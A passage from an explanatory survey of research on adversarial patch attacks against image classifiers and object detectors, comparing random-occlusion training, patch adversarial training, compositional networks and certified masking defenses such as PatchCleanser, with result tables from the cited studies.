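| DenseNet-121 | 88.9% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.1% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| DeiT-B | 83.1% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

*Share of images on which the attack succeeded within 10,000 queries, from Gupta and colleagues.*

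Gupta and colleagues attacked DeiT-B, whose standard training recipe includes both CutMix and Random Erasing, the latter on about a quarter of the images. A single patch covering 2% of the image still fooled it 95.6% of the time. The study wasn't designed to test random occlusion and had no DeiT-B trained without erasing for comparison, so the benefit of erasing is unknown, but it can't be large when only 4.4% of the images withstood the attack. The attack needed more queries on DeiT-B, about 3,600 on average compared with 1,600 on ResNet-50, but this may be because DeiT-B is a transformer, since ViT-B/16 needed about 2,900.

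The bars are scattered over the image, unlike a typical adversarial patch, but they show how often an attack can succeed with contents as plain as Cutout's. Even when every bar was white, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 95.2% of the images. Yang and colleagues had similar success with well-placed gray rectangles. Training on randomly placed squares might help against such attacks, but a model that classifies images correctly with one square missing won't necessarily do so with twenty bars placed by an attacker.

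Robustness to transferred patches does not carry over to these attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s trained on faint perturbations, the type of training that did comparatively well on ImageNet-Patch. The bars fooled both models on every image and took fewer queries than against the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Networks built to tolerate occlusion

Some networks tolerate occlusion because of their design, not their training images. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested whether this tolerance extends to patches optimized through queries. They compared three models:

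- an ordinary VGG16
- a VGG16 trained on optimized patches at random positions, using the code of Rao and colleagues
- a compositional network, or CompNet, which uses VGG16 to extract features but replaces its final layers with a model of how each object's parts are arranged

The experiments used the German traffic signs and PASCAL3D+, a dataset of photographs of objects such as cars. Patches covered up to 10% of each object photograph and 1% of each sign.

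| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 95.2% | 7.0% |
| Patch-trained VGG16 | 96.0% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.7% |
| CompNet | 98.2% | 80.5% | 61.7% | 34.6% |
| CompNet, fine-tuned and combined with VGG16 | not tested | not tested | 93.0% | 22.5% |

*Accuracy under a Sparse-RS attack with one patch, calculated from the clean accuracies and attack success rates of Cosgrove and colleagues.*

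On objects, the CompNet kept most of its accuracy without any training on patches, while patch adversarial training protected less than a quarter of the images. On signs, the CompNet was more robust than patch adversarial training but had trouble distinguishing similar signs, such as speed limits with different numbers. Cosgrove and colleagues recovered most of the clean accuracy by fine-tuning the CompNet's features and using it only when an ordinary network had low confidence. These changes also removed most of its advantage over patch adversarial training.

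The patch-trained model's 19.7% accuracy on signs is surprisingly low. In white-box tests by Rao and colleagues, the same type of training kept accuracy at around 84% to 89%, even against larger patches. One likely reason for the gap is that Rao and colleagues kept patches off the symbol at the center of the sign, while Cosgrove and colleagues describe no such restriction. The networks and image sizes also differed.

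Splitting the patch into several pieces with the same total area also defeated patch adversarial training. Against the patch-trained model, the success rate of Yang and colleagues' texture attack on objects rose from 34.2% with one patch to 79.5% with four and 95.7% with eight. Against the CompNet, it rose from 7.8% to 24.9% and 49.2%.

Cosgrove and colleagues did not test a model trained with random occlusion. They mention earlier work in which augmentation had only limited success making ordinary networks robust to natural occlusion.

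### Why built-in tolerance may work better

A CompNet has an explicit way to ignore part of an image. At each position in its feature map, it compares two models and uses the one that better fits the features there. The object class model describes the features expected at that position. The outlier model, learned from images without any of the objects, describes occluders and background.

The outlier model is the same for every class, so a region that it explains favors none of them. Suppose an image of a stop sign has 16 regions, and each region adds a score to each class, with higher scores meaning a better fit:

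1. On the clean image, each region scores −2 under the "stop sign" model, −5 under the "speed limit" model and −4 under the outlier model. "Speed limit" therefore gets −4 from the outlier model instead of −5. "Stop sign" leads by 2 points per region, or 32 in total.
2. A patch that resembles neither sign covers one region. Both classes get the outlier score there, and the lead falls to 30.
3. A patch that looks exactly like part of a speed limit sign covers the region instead. "Speed limit" scores −1 there and "stop sign" gets the outlier score of −4, so the lead falls to 27.

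Even the best imitation takes only 5 points away from "stop sign". In a real CompNet, the class models also limit how high one position can score, because they measure only a feature vector's direction, not its length. An attacker therefore can't gain an unlimited advantage by making a feature extremely strong. Random occlusion training sets no such limit on an ordinary network.

The class models also depend on position, which may explain how a CompNet can ignore realistic object parts in the wrong place. In one example, the attack pasted pictures of wheels onto the image, and the CompNet treated them as occluders. But in several failures on traffic signs, the CompNet located the patch correctly and still mistook the sign for a similar one, because the patch covered the part that distinguished them.

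### What changes if the attacker gets the weights?

None of these experiments tested the models against a white-box attack, which is known to reduce accuracy much more than transferred patches do. The three standard models in the ImageNet-Patch table still classified 41% to 54% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary model under white-box patches of the same size in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*. Pintor and colleagues describe their benchmark as a preliminary check that is less accurate than attacking each model directly.

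The CompNet's results could also be too favorable, because Sparse-RS may miss a harmful patch that exists. Sparse-RS relies on changes in the score to guide its search. If the CompNet treats nearly every random patch as an occluder, most changes to the patch will barely affect the score, and the search may stall. An attacker with the weights could instead compute which pixels would make VGG16 produce features that fit the wrong class better than they fit the outlier model.

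Such a patch could also do more damage than the stop-sign example suggests, because each feature depends on a fairly wide area of the image, so a small patch can alter the features at many positions around it. The limit on each position would still apply, so the CompNet might remain more robust than an ordinary network, but Cosgrove and colleagues did not run the white-box attack that would test this.

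## Does random occlusion work better when patches are masked out at test time?

Random occlusion training is much more useful when the system covers the patch before classifying the image. The model then never processes the patch's contents, so it only has to classify an image with missing pixels, which Cutout trains it to do. For some defenses of this kind, researchers can prove that no patch up to a chosen size can change the classification of particular test images.

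### Missing pixels instead of misleading ones

Liu and colleagues tested the same face-recognition models against the same patches with and without masking. Their Cutout-trained model identified none of the faces correctly under the eyeglasses attack. When they blanked out exactly the pixels the attacker had changed, it identified 88.7% correctly.

| Attacked region, now covered | Ordinary training | Cutout | Irregular masks |
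|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 64.23% | 88.70% | 91.42% |
| Sticker | 82.96% | 90.83% | 92.56% |
| Respirator mask | 61.95% | 83.08% | 87.46% |
| Random rectangles | 79.27% | 90.82% | 92.12% |
| Irregular shapes | 55.32% | 71.93% | 78.90% |

*Accuracy on face recognition when the defense knows the patch's exact location, from Liu and colleagues.*

Covering the patch helps more than Cutout training does. On eyeglasses, covering it raises the ordinary model's accuracy from 0% to 64%, and Cutout training adds another 24 points. A few of those 24 points may come from better recognition in general, since Cutout also improved clean accuracy.

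The last column is for models trained on irregular masks, which Liu and colleagues make as follows:

1. Draw random strengths for wave patterns of many different widths.
2. Weaken the narrow waves, so that the broad ones dominate.
3. Add the waves together with an inverse Fourier transform, which gives a smooth, cloudy gray image.
4. Draw a random share between 0% and 100%, and cover that share of the pixels, starting with the brightest.

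Training on the resulting blobs improves on Cutout by 1 to 7 points. The gain is largest on irregular shapes, which come from the same procedure as the training blobs.

In practice, the defense has to find the patch first. Liu and colleagues trained a second network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. Against an attacker who ignores this network, the defense did almost as well on eyeglasses (91.39%) as when it was given the patch's exact location. But an attacker who has the second network's weights can optimize the patch to fool that network too. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues divided the image into an 8×8 grid and covered every cell in which the network marked more than 14 of the 196 pixels. This lowered accuracy on eyeglasses to 84.72% when the attacker ignores the network. It also doesn't guarantee that the defense will cover every patch.

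### Covering a patch without finding it

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks out patches without having to find them. It uses a fixed set of masks, spaced so that any patch up to a chosen size, wherever it lies, falls entirely within at least one of them.

For example, a 39×39 patch covers 3% of a 224×224 image. For a patch this size, PatchCleanser uses 69×69 masks that start 31 pixels apart, with six positions in each direction, for 36 masks in total. At least one mask always covers the whole patch, because along either axis the patch starts at most 30 pixels after the start of some mask and so ends within that mask's 69 pixels (30 + 39 = 69). The mask has to be as wide as the patch plus the spacing, minus one pixel. With only nine masks, the spacing is wider, so each mask has to be 100×100.

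At least one of the 36 masked copies is therefore free of the patch, but the defense doesn't know which one. A simple majority vote would not help, because the patch remains visible in most of the copies. PatchCleanser instead works in two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that led to a label other than the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
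3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the model predict "speed limit" under 34 masks. Another mask covers the whole patch, and the model predicts "stop". One more covers half of it, and the model predicts "yield". In the second round, the "yield" mask fails because adding the mask that covers the whole patch changes the prediction to "stop". The "stop" mask passes because the patch stays hidden whatever else the defense covers, so the defense returns "stop".

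### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee applies to every test image that the model classifies correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and call the mask that covers it C. With C in place, the image is identical to the clean image with C in place, whatever the patch contains. Every prediction made with C in place is therefore correct, with or without a second mask. It follows that none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

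- Step 1 would need all 36 predictions to be wrong, but the one under C is right.
- Step 2 would need a mask that leads to the same wrong label whichever second mask the defense adds. Adding C makes the prediction correct, so no such mask exists.
- Step 3 would need the most common label to be wrong. But C would then disagree with it, so step 2 would test C. Every prediction with C in place is correct, so C would pass, and the defense would return the right label before reaching step 3.

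To check whether an image can be certified, the tester runs the model on the clean image under each of the 36 masks and each of the 630 pairs of different masks. The image passes if all 666 predictions are correct. The check doesn't require an attack. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

Random occlusion suits this task because the model only has to classify 666 versions of each image correctly, all with blank squares much like Cutout's, rather than withstand optimized patches.

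An image that fails the certification check is not necessarily vulnerable, so actual accuracy under attack can be higher than certified accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had a certified robust accuracy of 63.6%. Its measured accuracy was 77.2% against patches optimized for 100 iterations at one position, and 69.9% against patches optimized for 200 iterations at ten positions. The undefended transformer scored 1.7% and 0%. Xiang and colleagues optimized these patches against the undefended model, so an attack optimized against the whole defense might lower accuracy further, but not below 63.6%.

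### How much does Cutout training add?

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so Xiang and colleagues could compare models with and without Cutout training. Their version of Cutout puts two 128×128 squares at random positions on each 224×224 training image. They enlarged images from lower-resolution datasets to 224×224.

| Dataset | ResNet, no Cutout | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, no Cutout | Transformer, Cutout |
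|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.9% | 65.3% | 18.4% | 71.7% |

*Certified robust accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image (first two rows) or 2.4% (the others), from Xiang and colleagues.*

Cutout doubled the ResNet's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised it even more on house numbers. It did not lower clean accuracy in any of these ten comparisons. Without masking at test time, random occlusion gave Rao and colleagues' model almost no protection on CIFAR-10. They used a smaller network and larger patches, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

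The results on CIFAR-10 are also far better than the 30.3% that Chiang and colleagues reached against patches of the same size. Their method only works with small networks, while PatchCleanser can use large networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Cutout adds less on ImageNet, where it raised the transformer's certified robust accuracy by only 2.7 points and that of ResMLP, a third type of network, by 0.7 points. Xiang and colleagues partly attribute this to ImageNet being hard to train on. They also note that transformers already tolerate masked pixels well. For a transformer on ImageNet, nearly all of the protection therefore comes from masking at test time.

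### Training on the worst-placed masks

Cutout lowers the average loss over randomly placed squares, but an image only passes the check if the model withstands the worst pair of masks. Saha and colleagues noticed that Cutout-trained models failed on some pairs that left enough of the object visible for a person to recognize it. Their method, Greedy Cutout, looks for such pairs during training:

1. Apply each mask to the training image separately and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
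2. Leave that mask in place, try each of the others as a second mask, and again keep the one that gives the highest loss.
3. Train on the image with both masks and the original label.

With nine masks, this takes 9 + 8 = 17 extra forward passes per image, compared with 45 for testing every pair. With 36 masks, it takes 71 instead of 666. Saha and colleagues recommend a version that combines both sizes. In each round, it tests the nine large masks, then only the four small masks that together cover the worst large one, which takes 26 passes in total.

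| Choice of training masks | Extra passes per image | Certified with 9 masks | Certified with 36 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| Over the region most important to the prediction | 4 | 46.9% | 51.1% |
| Greedy search, large masks | 17 | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Greedy search, both sizes | 26 | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| Greedy search, small masks | 71 | 50.0% | 57.6% |
| Every pair of large masks | 45 | 51.6% | 54.9% |

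*Certified robust accuracy of a ResNet on ImageNet against 3% patches, from Saha and colleagues.*

Testing every pair of large masks worked no better than the 17-pass greedy search. Covering the region that mattered most to the prediction helped much less, so hiding the most important part of the object does not fully explain why some masks are the most harmful. Saha and colleagues suggest that the masks' long edges also affect predictions.

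When the defense uses nine masks, training with random masks scores 6.5 points lower than training with masks chosen by exhaustive search. Training on the worst case therefore still helps when the patch is covered, but by much less than it did on CIFAR-10 without masking, where Rao and colleagues compared random occlusion with patch adversarial training.

For a vision transformer and 36 masks, replacing ordinary Cutout with Greedy Cutout raised certified robust accuracy against 3% patches from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. The trade was worse against 1% patches, where certified robust accuracy rose only 0.4 points, from 65.2% to 65.6%, and clean accuracy fell 1.4 points.

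Greedy Cutout also loses much of random occlusion's advantage in training time. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the 17-pass search makes each training step nearly seven times as long. Total training time may still be modest, because Saha and colleagues started from pretrained networks and trained them for only ten more epochs.

### Pictures with several objects

PatchCleanser returns one label per image, but many systems have to list every type of object in an image. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) split this task into a yes-or-no question for each type of object and apply PatchCleanser to each question.

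Average precision is high when a system finds most of the objects present and reports few that are absent. Certified average precision counts only the answers that no patch can change. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 types of object, both kinds of Cutout training raised certified average precision against 2% patches by 6 to 7 points, and Greedy Cutout did almost a point better than random Cutout. On clean images, the defended model's average precision was 83.8% without Cutout training, 85.0% with random Cutout and 85.3% with Greedy Cutout, compared with about 91% for an undefended model.

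Even the version with Greedy Cutout had a certified average precision of only 41.8%. Jacob and colleagues think this is because many MS-COCO objects are small, so masks easily hide them. They raised the figure to 44.9% by taking into account that a single patch can only be in one place. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, and a patch near the top could hide a group of people. Checking each object separately would certify none of them, but the attacker has to choose one position, so the system will always find at least one of the three.

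### One round of masking

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking and reports a certified robust accuracy of 75.5% for its vision transformer against 2% patches on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They trained the model with the same kind of Cutout but did not test a version without it, so the result does not show how much random occlusion contributed.

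CertMask arranges its masks so that six of them cover any patch. If all the predictions agree on a label, the defense returns it. Otherwise, it returns a label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common label.

The 75.5% figure does not seem to be a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's. Lyu and colleagues prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote then returns the right label. Suppose the picture shows a dog, six masks cover the patch completely, and a seventh covers most of it. If the model predicts "dog" under those seven masks and "cat" under all the others, no label appears exactly six times, and the defense returns "cat" even though all six predictions without the patch were correct. PatchCleanser's second round prevents this kind of error.

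A single round doesn't necessarily save time either. Lyu and colleagues point out that their number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But their 48×48-pixel masks are only slightly larger than the 32×32 patch, so they need many more masks to cover every position. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser usually needs little more than 36 predictions for a clean image, and at most 1,296 for an attacked one.

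### What does masking cost?

All these defenses need extra computation at test time. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, estimate that many of the strongest certified defenses take 10 to 100 times as much computation per image as an undefended model. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image with a vision transformer and 36 masks, compared with 17 milliseconds for the transformer alone. Using four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified robust accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. PatchDEMUX took 5.7 seconds per image with 36 masks, about 180 times as long as its undefended model.

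*PATCHCURE* saves time by running the first layers of the network only once and masking their output instead of the image. Those layers combine information only from nearby pixels, which keeps the patch's influence within a small area. The fastest version runs about as fast as an undefended model. It certifies at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier defenses of similar speed, but fewer than PatchCleanser.

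The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size. Overestimating it lowers certified robust accuracy, because the masks hide more of the image. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser's transformer certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against 32×32 patches, 46.1% against 64×64 patches and 20.5% against 112×112 patches. Underestimating the size is worse, because the guarantee no longer applies if no mask covers the whole patch.

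The shape and number of patches matter too. A long, thin patch can have the same area as a small square but extend beyond any mask made for squares. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, but using them lowered certified robust accuracy on 500 ImageNet images from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified robust accuracy on these images was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

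Masking can fail when patches don't match the assumption. Liu and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against their own face patches, and its accuracy was 63.2% on stickers but 5.2% on eyeglasses and 0.4% on respirators. Eyeglass frames and respirators spread across much of the face, so PatchCleanser's masks probably left parts of them visible.

Masking can't help if the patch hides the only useful part of the picture. Xiang and colleagues found that certified robust accuracy was generally higher for images with larger objects and varied greatly between classes. For their transformer, it was 100% on hamsters but only 4% on Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed.

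## Does the answer change for object detectors?

Random occlusion training probably gives object detectors little protection against a white-box attacker either, but there is much less evidence than for classifiers. One small study of infrared cameras found a large benefit, though possibly only against patches made for a different model. Another study optimized new patches against the trained detector and found that augmentation that included noise made almost no difference. No published experiment seems to have trained a detector with standard Cutout or Random Erasing and then optimized patches against it, or tested such a detector on printed patches.

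### Why a free substitute is tempting

A classifier gives an image one label, while a detector has to find every object, draw a box around it and label it. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family do this in a single pass. For each of many possible boxes, they compute an objectness score (the estimated chance that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. Attackers usually want to hide an object, often a person, so they optimize the patch to lower these scores.

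Patch adversarial training takes more computation for detectors because each object in an image may need its own patch. With ten objects, trying four moves for each patch separately would add 40 forward passes to every attack step, instead of the four needed for a single patch.

Universal patches for detectors also take a long time to optimize. In *IPG*, the 2025 study that introduced Incremental Patch Generation, optimizing a single ordinary patch against YOLOv5 took 49.4 hours on one high-end graphics card. At that rate, 50 training patches would take 103 days.

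### Patches that hide objects from a distance

A detector uses an object's surroundings to recognize it, so a patch can prevent the detection of objects it doesn't cover. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) put patches in the top left corner of photographs and tested only on types of object that the patch did not overlap. The patches covered less than 6% of the image. Patches optimized for individual images lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.0% to 55.4%.

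A patch of random noise in the same corner left it at 76.2%. Training on such patches would therefore have almost no errors to correct. This is an extreme case of the gap between average and worst-case patches found in classifiers.

The same study compared several ways to train the detector, using universal patches that each hid one type of object:

| Training | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
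| Ordinary | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Optimized patches, 30 iterations | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Optimized patches, 2,000 iterations | 64.0% | 41.6% |
| Objects pasted from other photographs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Penalty for using an object's surroundings | 76.1% | 64.8% |

*Mean average precision of YOLOv2, from Saha, Subramanya and colleagues.*

Pasting in random objects is a form of random occlusion, and here it beat training on optimized patches. It probably helped by separating objects from their usual surroundings, which blank squares would not do. Pasting in objects also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

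The patch-trained detectors did worse than the ordinary one even on clean images, so their training seems to have gone wrong. This makes the comparison weak evidence against patch adversarial training in general. The version with 2,000 iterations took almost six days to train.

### Incremental Patch Generation

Incremental Patch Generation produces training patches faster by optimizing each one on fewer images:

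1. Draw about 550 random images from the 23,453 available.
2. Optimize the patch on them for 200 epochs and save a copy.
3. Draw new images and continue from the current patch.

The attack method took 112.6 hours to produce 25 patches, or 4.5 hours each. The researchers used it to attack an ordinary YOLOv5 trained on MS-COCO and another trained with augmentation meant to help with occlusion. The augmentation multiplied pixel values, shifted or distorted the image, and replaced some pixels with Gaussian noise. In a separate experiment, they trained a detector on 50 optimized patches, with clean images making up half of the training data.

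| Training | Patches used in the test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Optimized against this model | 60.0% |
| Augmentation with noise | Optimized against this model | 59.3% |
| Ordinary | The 50 training patches | 62.1% |
| Optimized patches | The 50 training patches | 16.2% |
| Optimized patches | Optimized afresh against this model | 58.8% |

*Share of objects that YOLOv5 missed, from *IPG*. The first two rows come from one experiment and the last three from another.*

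Augmentation lowered attack success by only 0.7 percentage points. Training on optimized patches lowered it by 46 points for patches seen in training but only 3 points for new ones. The training patches were a fixed set made for the original model, so this was not full patch adversarial training.

Even the result on the training patches is doubtful. The patch-trained detector's mean average precision was 75.5% on images with those patches but 46.8% on clean images. Covering part of a scene should not make its objects easier to find. The test images may have overlapped with the training images, or the detector may have learned that a patch marks an object's position.

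The augmentation result is not a clean test of random occlusion either, because the study combined several augmentations and doesn't specify whether the noise filled one region, as in Random Erasing, or scattered pixels. The ordinary detector missed 52.5% of objects when they were covered with patches of plain random noise, and about 40% with no patch, judging by its clean recall. Much of the damage came from covering the objects, which random occlusion training should help with. Either that training doesn't help detectors much, or this augmentation was too mild.

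Repeating the cycle of attack and training helps only partly. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of optimizing patches against YOLOv10 and retraining it on them. Detectors from later rounds were more robust, but new patches still lowered their performance more than plain gray patches did.

### Random and optimized patches on infrared images

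Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct comparison in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*. They trained YOLOv5 to find people in infrared images, using either random or optimized patches at random positions. The random patches were black squares, squares with inverted colors, or uniform noise. They also trained some of the detectors to find the patches and label them "patch".

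The detectors were tested on two universal patches. One had freely optimized pixels, which no real material could reproduce in infrared. The other simulated warming and cooling pastes on a person's clothes and had only nine cells, each either hot or cold.

| Training patches | "Patch" label | Clean | Optimized pixels | Warming and cooling pastes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 92.0% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 1× |
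| Random | No | 91.9% | 50.9% | 65.8% | 1× |
| Random | Yes | 93.6% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 1× |
| Optimized | No | 92.6% | 81.3% | 78.8% | 5× |
| Optimized | Yes | 94.0% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 5× |

*Average precision for people, from Strack and colleagues.*

Against the patch with optimized pixels, training on random patches gave half the benefit of training on optimized patches without the extra label, and 96% of the benefit with it. Both shares are far higher than in the strongest tests on classifiers.

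The label may help because a hiding patch lowers objectness scores, and training the detector to report patches as objects raises them in the same place. What filled the squares also mattered. With the label, average precision was 41.1% when the squares were all black, the version most like Cutout, and 77.5% when they were all noise.

However, Strack and colleagues don't specify whether they optimized new test patches against each detector. If they made the patches on the ordinary detector, the results show only that training on random patches helps against transferred patches. The training on optimized patches was also weak. It added a new patch every 15 epochs, so the detector trained on at most four in 50 epochs. The test set had only 84 images with 154 people, and the attacks were digital simulations.

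A similar defense did badly when the attacker took it into account. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) describes a detector with an added patch label, trained on 200 optimized patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector defended this way, using patches optimized against the defense. Its average precision was 39.0%, compared with 37.3% for an undefended detector. The patch label in the infrared study could fail in the same way.

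### What better training on optimized patches achieves

Li and colleagues developed a training method that works much better and avoids most of the extra computation. It changes each training image as follows:

1. For each object, add a square patch with 50% probability, at a random position inside the object's box. Varying the position keeps the detector from using the patch as a clue to where the box is.
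2. Divide the patch into an 8×8 grid and keep the half of the cells with the largest gradients.
3. Optimize the pixels in those cells, along with a faint change to the whole image.

The method trains on each batch eight times in a row and carries the patches over from one pass to the next. Each backward pass computes the gradients for both the patches and the model's weights, so the attack needs no extra passes. Li and colleagues describe the total computation as comparable to that of ordinary training, so there is much less reason to use random patches instead.

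They trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on MS-COCO and tested it on people carrying a universal patch:

| Training | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% |
| Faint changes to the whole image | 56.1% |
| Optimized square patches | 35.4% |
| Optimized square patches and faint changes | 72.8% |
| Half the cells, chosen at random, and faint changes | 59.0% |
| Half the cells, chosen by gradient, and faint changes | 77.6% |

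*From Li and colleagues.*

The full method more than doubled average precision under attack and lowered it only slightly on clean images, from 96.2% to 95.4%. But training on optimized patches alone was no better than ordinary training, possibly because the training patches could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of its range.

In the row with randomly chosen cells, the contents of those cells were still optimized, so the row does not test random occlusion. The main experiments include no detector trained on random noise or erased regions.

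The benefit also depends on the detector. For DN-DETR, a transformer, average precision under the same attack rose from 2.4% to 56.3%. For FCOS, it rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%.

Li and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing clothes with adversarial patterns. The ordinary detector often missed the people, while the one trained with the full method found them in most frames. The videos came from the earlier studies that designed the clothes, so nobody had optimized the patterns against the new detector.

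### Masking defenses and printed patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defenses on 11 detectors, using 94 patches from 13 types of attack. Most of the defenses find and cover the patch, and two are certified. The benchmark includes *Adversarial YOLO*, but uses that method's patch label only to decide what to cover. It does not compare detectors trained with and without random noise or erasing.

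Patches that hide people lowered average precision from 92.7% to 30.7% across the undefended detectors. The best defense, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%. *Adversarial YOLO* reached 63.1%, far better than in the test by Li and colleagues, probably because these patches targeted only the undefended detectors. Zheng and colleagues got past several of the defenses by optimizing patches against them as well.

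The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares black, gray and reconstructed fills for the covered patches and finds no large difference overall. Cutout training might still help the detector cope with the covered region, as it does for classifiers, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

The benchmark does include 540 photographs of 30 printed patches, which Zheng and colleagues took at different distances, angles and light levels. The patches did less harm from further away, with average precision rising from about 60% to 85%. Most defenses that worked on digital images also worked on the photographs. One exception was PAD, which was among the best on digital images but often mistook people for patches in the photographs.

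### Recognizing patched images is a different task

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tried Cutout and random noise in a system that only decides whether an image contains a patch. The system computes features with a vision transformer and passes them to a simple classifier. They trained it on clean images and images with one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, then tested it on the other nine.

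| Training | New patches | New patches on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| No extra augmentation | 85% | 80% |
| Cutout | 83% | 81% |
| RandAugment (random standard image changes) | 86% | 78% |

*Accuracy at telling clean and patched images apart, from Kumar and Agarwal.*

Cutout made little difference. Kumar and Agarwal report a drop from 85.26% to 79.81% for training with random noise and conclude that noise doesn't help. But those figures nearly match the ones in the first row of the table, so the drop may come from testing on noisy images rather than from the training.

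Recognizing patches is almost the opposite of what random occlusion training is for. A robust detector should find the same objects with or without a patch, while a patch recognizer's output has to change when a patch appears. Cutout could even cause the recognizer to make mistakes by putting patch-like squares on images labeled as clean.

The recognizer was also tested only on existing patches, none of them optimized to fool it. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues trained a similar recognizer that was 98.3% accurate on their corner patches. When they optimized new patches to fool both the recognizer and YOLOv2, the recognizer's accuracy fell to 5.5%, and the new patches hid objects almost as well as the earlier ones.
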